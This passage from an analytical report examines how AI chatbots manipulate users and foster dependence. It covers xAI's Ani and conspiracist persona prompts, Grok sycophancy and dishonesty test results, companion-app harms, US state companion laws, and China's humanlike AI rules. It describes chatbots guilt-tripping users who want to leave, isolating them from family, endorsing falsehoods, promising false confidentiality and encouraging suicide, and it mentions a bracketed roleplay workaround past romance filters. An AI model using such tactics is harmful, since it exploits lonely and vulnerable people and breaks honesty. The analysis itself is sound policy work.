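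xAI could answer that Leo chose the character. Ani is visibly a cartoon, and jealous lovers are common in fiction. The text also reads more like notes for an actor than like a policy, and in one place it even tells the model to behave as a concise AI assistant. This is the argument from adult choice that supported Ana and the flirtatious sea captain, and it has some force. But the captain did not object when Ana closed the app. A person can knowingly choose a character without having agreed to be pressured into giving up an evening with friends.

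In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for Ani and several other characters, including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". The instructions told the conspiracist to sincerely believe its wild theories and "keep the human engaged" with follow-up questions. According to 404 Media, xAI explicitly told one character to convince users that conspiracy theories, such as one about a secret global cabal, were true.

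The conspiracist character may be harmless entertainment for someone who picks it as a joke, but someone who already half believes in the cabal may also pick it, and will then talk to a chatbot instructed to remove their remaining doubt. xAI's general prompt, the only one of the two it published, instructs Grok not to mislead the user, while the conspiracist's prompt instructs it to persuade people of things that are false.

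### What xAI measures

xAI's prompts may not mention manipulating the user, but its safety reports do. The Grok 4 card includes the model's ability to manipulate users among the things xAI wants to minimize. Its only measure for this is sycophancy. A user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, and the test records how far the model's accuracy falls.

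The table shows the main results as percentages. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) use much the same tests as the Grok 4 card. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) use revised tests, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's wrong answer | 7 | 19 (23 without reasoning) | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
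| Dishonesty: contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure | 43 | 49 (46 without reasoning) | 27 | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| Codeword game: tricking another AI model into saying a word | 13 | 0 | 8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Self-harm: failing to refuse or to direct the user to help | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.5 | 0.84 |

Sycophancy roughly tripled between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, from a rate of 7% to 19%. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right when the user makes no suggestion would get about 74 right after wrong suggestions at a rate of 7%, and about 65 at 19%. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and advertised its more natural conversation, but it does not explain the increase. The rate fell with Grok 4.20, but on a second test, which compares the model's replies to users with opposite beliefs, Grok 4.20 did no better than Grok 4.

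The dishonesty test compares a model's answer in a situation where lying is useful with its later answer about the same fact in a neutral setting. Under xAI's December 2025 safety framework, the company can release a model if it lies on fewer than half of these questions, a very generous limit for a company whose stated aim is truth. Grok 4.1, released a month earlier, would have passed by one percentage point.

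For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. This is fair, since speaking in character isn't lying, but it means the test would probably not count a declaration of love from Ani. None of the five cards reports a test of Ani or any other character.

The "Harmful manipulation" section of the Grok 4.20 card consists of the codeword game, in which Grok has 15 turns to make a smaller, older xAI model say a secret word. Grok may not say the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. xAI calls the test "particularly simple" and concludes from Grok's poor score that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

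That conclusion is reasonable for large disinformation campaigns, the danger xAI has in mind. But the game measures skill against another AI model, whereas Google tested Gemini's influence on people. It also doesn't measure how often Grok manipulates people unprompted. A chatbot could be bad at planting codewords and still make a lonely person feel guilty for logging off, which takes much less skill.

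In the same card, xAI reports having a second AI system act out long scenarios with Grok, some of them with a user who held persistent delusions. Grok 4.20 endorsed the delusions in 2% of cases, down from 8% for Grok 4.1. It also consistently denied having first-person experiences. Both findings are close to what the other developers want. But xAI also found that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more faithfully, including bad ones. When the prompt encouraged misuse, it broke the rules in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. It may well also follow a prompt to play a possessive girlfriend more faithfully.

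The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 include no manipulation test, although xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect two weeks before the first card, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It defines this as misuse of a highly manipulative model that could cause large-scale harm. The framework has a subsection on how xAI addresses each of the other three risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control), but none on manipulation.

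Instead, the two cards have a section on behaviors, which covers honesty and sycophancy, and one on mental health. The mental-health test includes longer conversations, and a model fails it by helping with self-harm, by refusing without pointing the user to help, or by missing an implied crisis. The test would catch a dangerous reply to a desperate person, but it wouldn't catch a reply that makes an unhappy person more dependent on the chatbot. xAI had reason to focus on other things, because at release both models served mainly programmers and office workers, though it planned to bring them to its consumer apps later.

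### Whether honesty and openness are enough

A defender of xAI could argue that these two principles make a separate rule on manipulation unnecessary. Much manipulation depends on a false statement, which a chatbot that never deceives can't make. A truthful chatbot would not have told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman, or told Vera that the company would erase it on Friday. xAI's ban on deliberately misleading the user is also broader than Google's ban on harmful inaccuracies. It arguably covers the supplement message, which was misleading as a whole even though every sentence was true.

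Publishing the prompt would then address the developer's own conduct. Most people can't tell whether a company has told its chatbot to flatter them, but anyone can read a published prompt, and one reader is enough to raise the alarm. A reader did so in February 2025, and xAI quickly changed the prompt. A short published list of rules offers more protection than a long secret one such as Meta's.

The argument from truthfulness fails when a chatbot manipulates someone with painful truths. Suppose Martin, a retired man who lives alone, tells Grok that he might go to choir practice this evening. Grok replies that nobody spoke to him at the last practice, that his daughter hasn't called for three weeks, and that it is always there if he would rather stay in and talk. Martin told Grok the first two things himself, and the third is accurate. He stays at home, and Grok has used his loneliness to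 keep him in the conversation without saying anything false.

The defender might reply that Grok misled Martin by selecting only the discouraging facts, and that a chatbot that really sought the truth would have added that choirs take time to get to know. But Martin already knew all of this, so Grok hid nothing from him. Grok did the damage by choosing to remind him of the discouraging facts at that moment. A rater could stretch the word "mislead" to cover this, but would then have to decide whether an emphasis is fair. A rule on manipulation requires the same judgment, so it would be clearer to write that rule.

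The ban on deception also would not stop Grok from slowly replacing Martin's other company by being warm, attentive and available at all hours, because none of that involves saying anything untrue.

Openness has a different weakness. Readers can spot a bad instruction in a prompt, but they are less likely to notice a missing rule, and they can't see habits that come from training. xAI also points out that Grok answers in public on X, where people can comment on its mistakes. But it concedes in the same framework that most people use AI in private, which limits how much outsiders can report. For example, nobody else would have seen Martin's conversation.

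The persona prompts are the best argument for publishing more. Ani's instructions are easy to judge once people can read them, and users could have done so from the start if xAI had published them with the others. xAI could also easily add a rule against manipulation. It reports that an instruction to be honest in Grok 4's system prompt reduced lying, so it could try one that forbids Grok to use loneliness, grief or fear to keep someone talking, and test it in the same way. For the rule to work with Ani, xAI would first have to change the character's personality.

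## Limit dependence: companion-app policies under legal pressure

A companion app can't adopt Sparrow's rule against building a relationship with the user, because it sells that relationship. Replika has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi has sold companions with "a soul". xAI's Ani is a competing companion. Operators have instead promised to limit the harm these relationships can do by keeping children out, reminding users that the character is artificial and directing people in crisis to help. Many of these promises followed a death, a lawsuit or a regulator's order, and American states are now writing some of them into law.

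### Rules for characters and rules for their creators

On Character.AI, anyone can make a character by writing a name, a greeting and a description. The company's model then produces every reply. The community guidelines prohibit some creations, such as characters that sexualize minors. Like an acceptable-use policy, they apply to people, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. The company's training and filters act on the model, and it can change them for all characters at once.

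The difference matters when a chatbot does something its creator never asked for, because a rule for creators wouldn't cover it. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told testers from two American consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this from a notice filed by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, and points out that the company was by then offering users' conversations for sale with its other assets. Someone who believed the promise would have confided more, so it fits the definition of manipulation that El-Sayed and colleagues proposed. But the creator might have written only that the character was a kind psychologist, and left the model to come up with the promise.

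Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), but a character that called itself a good friend could still make the same promise.

Replika and Nomi users mostly design their own companions, so there is usually no separate creator for the developer to regulate, and only rules for the model can protect users. Nomi's developer has been reluctant to write strict ones. In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that a Nomi companion had encouraged a user, who was deliberately testing it, to kill himself. The company replied that it did not want to "censor" the companion's language and thoughts. A companion can listen to someone's suicidal thoughts without encouraging suicide, though the company was reasonably worried that crude filters cut off people who need to talk about painful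 subjects.

Chai, another companion app, added a crisis feature in 2023 after a Belgian widow blamed her husband's suicide on his conversations with one of its characters. The app began showing a supportive notice beneath conversations it identified as unsafe. Measures like this respond to what the user types, so they don't address a character that makes an otherwise contented user, who never mentions self-harm, feel guilty for leaving.

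### How Character.AI closed its chats to teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had withdrawn from his family and activities, and that the character had told him it loved him and asked him to come home to it.

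The company announced new protections when she sued. They included a clearer notice in every chat that the character was not a real person, a notification after an hour's use, a message directing users to a suicide helpline, and changes to its models for minors. Only the model changes affected what characters would say. With the notices alone, a character could still declare love, and a teenager had to keep the warning in mind while the character contradicted it.

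More families sued. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day, and gradually lowered that limit. Teenagers could still use characters in more structured features, such as making stories. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

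Ending open-ended chat for minors is the closest a large companion company has come to banning relationships with its chatbots. This rule is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden remarks, since nobody has to judge whether a declaration of love was too intense. But it works only if the company knows a user's age, and it stops at 18, when users can begin the conversations the company had considered unsafe for them until then.

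### Laws that require notices and suicide protocols

New York passed the first American law specifically on companion chatbots in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

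The law covers only systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. A companion that never raised emotional subjects itself might fall outside it.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires an operator to reveal that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. The operator must also publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to have sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027,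 operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Neither New York's law nor California's has a rule on manipulation or emotional dependence. Suppose Ruth talks to a companion for 50 minutes every night. When she says goodnight, it tells her that it will lie awake missing her and that her sister has never listened to her as it does. In New York she will have seen one notice that she isn't talking to a human, and her conversation is too short for a second. In California she may see none, because she already knows she is talking to an AI. A notice can correct a false belief about what the companion is, but Ruth has no such belief, and the operator has broken neither law.

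### Laws that name the techniques

In 2025 California's legislature also passed *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, which would have prohibited companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it would amount to a ban on minors using these products. His reading was fair, because a language model can produce almost anything under enough pressure, and hardly any operator could show that its chatbot was incapable of harm. The 2026 laws instead require "reasonable measures" to prevent particular kinds of remarks.

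Washington's law comes closest to the rule on manipulation that most developers' documents lack. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It gives eight examples:

- prompting the minor to return for emotional support or company;
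- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partnership;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging the minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
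- discouraging breaks;
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship.

The same law protects adults in one respect, by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human to any user, including when asked. A rule like this would have covered Big sis Billie's assurances to Thongbue Wongbandue, though he lived in New Jersey.

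Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list. It requires reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations meant to maximize a minor's time with a companion, and against unsolicited messages that arouse guilt or sympathy when the minor tries to leave. It also covers simulated romantic interest and emotional dependence on the user, but lists them as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to think the companion was human. An operator could therefore argue that romantic messages from an obviously artificial character aren't covered.

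In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but California's definition of a companion chatbot may well include it, since the definition covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with some exceptions.

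The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) prohibits several things that Sparrow's rules prohibited, but only with children. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent it from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or from flattering the child out of proportion to the context. The text doesn't separately ban making a child feel guilty for leaving, although a companion that said it would be lonely would be claiming an emotion.

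Adam's Law also requires default settings that limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and stop the companion from carrying memories between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, though the law allows memory for users aged 16 and over if the operator adds certain safeguards. A time limit can reduce dependence even when nothing the companion says is manipulative. However, the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager can switch to another app.

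| Law | In force | For all users | For minors | Manipulation or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S3008C | 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Nothing extra | Not covered |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice if a user would be misled; suicide protocol | AI disclosure; break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Not covered |
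| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours; no claims to be human; suicide protocol | Hourly notice; limits on sexual content | Eight named techniques, minors only |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Notice if a user would believe the companion human; suicide protocol | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Rewards, guilt at parting and simulated dependence, minors only |
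| California SB 1119 | Chatbot duties from 1 July 2027 | Keeps SB 243's notice and suicide protocol | Time limits; memory and push notifications off; parental controls | Flattery, emotional reliance and discouraging breaks, minors only |

From January 2027, the law in Washington or Oregon would therefore protect Ruth's 15-year-old daughter Maya if she heard the same goodnight as her mother. It would not protect Ruth, even though she, like Leo with Ani, had chosen a companion without agreeing to be pressured.

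Read literally, California's legislation also appears to leave six months in which no state law on companions requires operators to remind teenagers to take breaks. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for minors without setting a date, and California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new duties for chatbots do not begin until 1 July 2027.

Other states have stayed closer to the older pattern of notices and crisis referrals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion laws by mid-2026 and names eleven. All require crisis protocols and some form of reminder that the user is talking to AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island, like New York, require the reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require it only for minors. Most states also restrict romance, emotional manipulation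 or claims to be human in chats with minors.

### What counts as a violation

Operators can be liable for a minor's treatment only if they know, or ought to know, the user's age. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) ranks the first three laws on this point. SB 243 applies only if the operator actually knows that a user is a minor. Washington's law also covers chatbots "directed to minors," a phrase it doesn't define. Oregon's also applies if the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, which may oblige companies to act on clues such as talk of homework. SB 1119 goes further and requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option would also protect Ruth, but her companion would no longer remember earlier conversations unless the operator knew she was an adult.

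The distinction between process harm and outcome harm affects who can enforce SB 1119. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without showing that anyone suffered. An intentional violation affecting 2,200 children could bring $33 million in penalties. Maya could sue only over actual harm, meaning serious emotional distress or a financial loss of more than $1,000. If guilt-tripping messages led her to spend $20 a month for two years, she would have lost $480 and couldn't sue over the money.

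The law's independent audits should help to find violations that no child reports. The first are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. These probably include most companies whose main business is companionship, so until then the audits will mainly cover large companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, a supporter of the law.

Gluck expects two legal difficulties. Rules about what a chatbot may say to a minor could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and terms such as Washington's ban on discouraging breaks may be so broad that companies can't tell what they prohibit. For example, "Do you want to hear how the story ends?" might discourage a break, or it might just be part of telling a story. The ban on simulated loneliness is easier to apply, for the same reason that Sparrow's rule on feelings is.

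### The American inquiry and the Italian fine

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. It also asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm. These questions addressed dependence more directly than New York's law did, because they covered the companies' business as well as warnings. But the orders were for a study, so they require answers and do not change what a chatbot may do. Congress was also investigating, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes how this scrutiny influenced the states' bills.

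Italy acted earlier, using a data protection law that doesn't specifically cover companion apps. In February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned about the app's effect on children and emotionally fragile people, and about the lack of a working age check. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and failing to verify ages. The Garante was partly worried about emotional influence, but the breaches it punished concerned data. A companion app could comply with these requirements and still manipulate its users, for example by telling Ruth that her sister doesn't listen.

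### What the buyer of Character.AI has promised

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December the company selected two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC is to buy the app, brand and AI models for over $32 million (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for assets including a license to some of the technology. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a New York venture fund, Octave Fund I, set up Smirks and Pangs in November. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).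 A court hearing on both deals is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them by the end of the month.

The announcement's only specific commitment about children is that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. It also says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but it doesn't mention the end of open-ended chat for minors, the hourly notification, the helpline message or any rule on how characters behave. Excluding teenagers' existing accounts from the sale doesn't prevent the new owner from accepting new ones.

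A company's promise about its own conduct can lapse when the company is sold, unless the contract or the court preserves it. The buyer may well intend to keep every safeguard, and reopening teenagers' chats would be risky after so many lawsuits. The attorneys general had asked for nine conditions on the sale, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the form of contract offered to bidders in November. Those conditions concerned users' data, not what characters say. State laws continue to apply after a sale because they cover whoever operates the app.

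### Comfort, choice and income

Even lawmakers who want to restrict companions accept that they can do good. The Washington law's findings mention accessible emotional support, and the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) acknowledges that companions can offer comfort. A night-shift worker might have nobody else awake to talk to. If 50 minutes with a companion helps her sleep, an operator can reasonably ask why the state should be more concerned about that than about 50 minutes of television.

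Operators can also argue that taking a companion away hurts people. Soon after the Garante's order in 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Many users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers, and some described grief. Luka had encouraged users to become attached to their companions, but it gave them no warning of the change. In March, it restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Character.AI handled its own withdrawal more carefully, giving teenagers about four weeks' notice and reducing their hours in stages.

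California's new law could cause a smaller version of the same problem. On 1 July 2027, a 15-year-old who has talked to one character for a year may find that it no longer remembers them, unless a parent changes the setting. The rule is sensible for new users, since memory is a large part of what makes a companion seem to know someone. For existing users, operators could explain the change in advance and introduce it gradually.

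The objection to these policies is that the company profits from the attachment it offers to manage. It writes the rules for how its chatbot says goodbye, measures how long people stay, and decides which model to release. Making the goodbyes gentler may reduce its income.

Profiting from loyalty doesn't prove manipulation, since a good café also depends on people coming back. What matters is why they come back. If Ruth returns because she enjoys the conversation, the operator loses little by forbidding the chatbot to make her feel guilty for leaving or to criticize her family, and it can still comfort her. If the operator would lose many subscribers by forbidding these things, pressure was keeping those subscribers, and the comfort the chatbot offers doesn't justify that part of the business.

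Forbidding such remarks wouldn't end dependence, because people can also become dependent on a companion that is always kind and available. California has addressed this for children with a time limit. An operator could offer adults the same limit as an optional setting, which would reduce its income only from people who had decided to spend less time on the app.

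## Leave it to the state: Chinese developers and China's rules on humanlike AI

China has a national rule on humanlike AI that also protects adults, while the American laws that restrict manipulation by companion chatbots mostly protect minors. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July. The measures forbid companies to make users emotionally dependent at the expense of their real relationships, or to use emotional manipulation to lead users into decisions that harm them.

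China's best-known chatbots include DeepSeek's assistant, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao. MiniMax runs two companion apps, Xingye for China and Talkie for other countries. Each company can set its own standards for how its chatbots influence users, in its terms or in private training instructions, but where the Measures apply, it must also meet the state's minimum.

Some of these developers also let people download their models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Neither license has rules on how a model may treat its users.

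### From video feeds to companions

China has regulated AI one use at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services such as video feeds, search rankings and online shopping. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require a special mode for minors and an option to turn off personalized recommendations, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in a survey of China's AI rules.

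Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to stop minors from relying too heavily on it or becoming addicted to it. In September 2025, a new version of the national AI safety governance framework listed dependence on humanlike AI among the risks. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

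The regulator published a draft of the Measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments for a month. On the day the final rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI. More than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. The survey doesn't show that chatbots caused this preference, since children who find other children difficult may turn to chatbots.

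### What the Measures count as manipulation

Article 8 bars companies from catering excessively to users or inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging their real relationships. It also bars companies from using emotional manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests.

Ruth's companion would probably break the ban on dependence when it says goodnight and talks about missing her and about the sister who never listens. If Ruth then called her sister less often, a regulator could point to a damaged relationship.

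The final text bans emotional manipulation only when it leads users to decisions that harm them, so a companion chatbot that frightened a patient into the right treatment would not break the rule. The December draft went further, forbidding companies to harm users' dignity or mental health through emotional manipulation, whether or not a decision followed. It separately banned "emotional traps" that led to unreasonable decisions, even if those decisions did not harm the user. The final text therefore shifted the focus from the harm of being manipulated towards the harm of the resulting decision.

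The harm doesn't have to be severe, however. A companion that scared a woman into spending $20 a month on a useless supplement could break the rule, although her loss would be far below Google's threshold for harmful manipulation. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, similarly told Legal Daily (2026) in an interview about companion robots that companies should not exploit a user's illness, age or other objective weakness to induce unreasonable spending or transfers of property.

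Under Article 10, a service must not have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or making them dependent. Such a goal is hard to prove from a conversation but much easier from a system prompt. If a company in China wrote instructions like those xAI gave Ani, which call for a codependent relationship, a regulator who obtained them would have strong evidence.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

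The final version is stricter than the draft on minors and penalties, and more lenient in several other places.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally with people | Only sustained emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools are exempt if they don't involve it |
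| Long use | After two hours, a pop-up reminder to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
| Leaving | Easy exit; no blocking | Easy exit; no obstruction by continuing the conversation or other means |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
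| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other humanlike services under age 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of relatives or others close to the user | Guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt help; no ban on imitating relatives |
| Training on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Consent required only for sensitive personal information |
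| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | The same measures, plus fines |

The rule on leaving is the easiest to apply to a manipulative chatbot. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must end promptly. A regulator can check the log to see whether the companion kept going, without deciding whether its reply exploited loneliness. Ruth's goodnight is a harder case because she may not have used the keyword. A reply of "Sleep well" would be normal, but a plea to stay would look like obstruction.

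The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide. A company with millions of users would have needed staff to read and answer private messages at any hour, which is expensive and intrusive. But a trained person might notice things that a model misses. The final text keeps the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact. That will often help, although it could make things worse for a teenager whose guardian is causing the distress.

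The final rules allow Vera, the 81-year-old widow, to have a companion that speaks as her late husband, which the draft would have banned. Hearing his voice might comfort her, and the Measures encourage companionship services for older people. But a plea to keep paying would be much harder to resist in her husband's voice. For protection, she would have to rely on the general bans on manipulation and dependence, which cover a service only after a regulator has interpreted them.

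### How a state rule differs from a company's clause

OpenAI decides whether its models meet the Model Spec and can rewrite the document when it likes, and nobody outside the company can fine it for breaking a clause. In China, regulators including the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries responsible for industry and public security enforce the Measures, and operators can't change them.

The rule binds the company that offers the service, not the model. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies will have to comply with the bans through steps such as checking training data and filtering output. A clause written by a developer can guide the model more directly, because the company can train the model on it. Chinese companies still need such clauses, and the Measures leave them to write their own.

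Before launching a humanlike service, an operator must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial regulator. It must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, or if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report covers matters such as training data, hours of use, users' ages, and responses to crises and complaints. Regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that an app has completed its assessment. Google, Meta and xAI don't have to give anyone this kind of information about their chatbots' influence on adults. The Measures don't require anyone to publish the reports, so users learn little from them.

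The fines are small. Regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if it endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. MiniMax made $18.75 million in revenue from Xingye and Talkie in the first nine months of 2025, according to its share prospectus, as cited in Beijing Daily's report on supervising AI companions (2026). At that rate, the maximum fine is less than half a day's revenue from the two apps. Including fines is still a change of direction, because regulators removed them from the 2023 rules on generative AI before issuing the final text, as PwC (2023) noted in a client commentary.

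Companies have more to fear from losing their service. Regulators can summon senior managers, suspend new registrations and, in serious cases, order the service to close. But the Measures provide no compensation for users, whereas California's laws let an injured user sue.

### What companies did

The largest companies removed the features in Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that let people create their own characters or companions. Tencent did so in June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that Doubao's version would close on 15 July, citing adjustments to the product, and Alibaba gave Qwen's users six days' notice that it was removing humanlike characters (Stanciuc 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). By comparison, Character.AI had given teenagers about four weeks' notice.

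There are two plausible explanations for these closures. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter, that platforms could not check every character. If a user built a study tool that gradually became a companion, Zhang said, the company would be in breach. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song and Wen (2026) of National Business Daily that companies were closing these features because compliance was costly and it was difficult to know what regulators would count as emotional interaction.

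Many users moved to companion apps such as Xingye and ByteDance's own Maoxiang. Beijing Daily found them discussing how to transfer a character's personality and get around restrictions, while some companies advertised to attract them. The closures may therefore have pushed some people from a general assistant to products built entirely around companionship.

Smaller apps changed under pressure from regulators and the press. Feng's newspaper had tested several in April and May and found teenage modes that users could skip with a tap and characters that made sexual hints. The local regulator in Hangzhou then had one app, EchoMe, removed from app stores. Another, MoMood, suspended its service and returned with an age check.

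The remaining apps were still far from compliant just before the rules took effect. He (2026), also of Southern Metropolis Daily, tested ten of them and found that all had a mode for minors but none fully blocked intimate role-play. In Maoxiang, a character agreed to be the tester's father and said the tester should now share private thoughts only with him. In Zhumengdao, a character agreed to be the tester's partner and asked them to swear never to like anyone else. Some characters refused a romance at first but accepted once the tester typed, in brackets, that time had passed and the two had fallen in love, a workaround that a filter checking each message separately will miss.

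Some replies in the same test were better. When the tester wrote that they wanted to talk only to the chatbot forever, most characters encouraged them to stay in touch with parents and friends.

After 15 July, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao showed users a reminder after two hours of use. Zhumengdao also limited minors to 40 minutes a day and 200 yuan of purchases a month, and Xingye blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., according to Beijing Daily's report on minors' access (2026). But new users of all three apps could start without proving their age. A month later, Beijing News (2026) described a ninth-grade student who had three adult accounts and one for minors. Her adult accounts offered mostly romantic stories and had no time limit.

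Adults got fewer changes, although Article 8 protects them too. After ten exchanges with a new Xingye character, a Beijing Daily reporter saw a notice about newly recorded secrets. Reading them cost 4 yuan, about 60 cents. Other payments unlocked a declaration of love or the character's private notes. Each purchase is small, and many games sell the next chapter of a story, but Xingye sells this content to users who may have become attached to the character, when they are most curious about what it thinks of them. A regulator could call that emotional manipulation or ordinary entertainment, and the text of Article 8 doesn't make clear which it is.

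### The case for a state rule

A state rule makes treating users well less of a commercial disadvantage. If every operator in the country has to let users leave, none can win subscribers by having its characters plead with users to stay when a rival's don't. Chen Liang, who heads an AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, made the related argument to Economic Information Daily (2026) that the rules push companies away from maximizing immersion and user retention.

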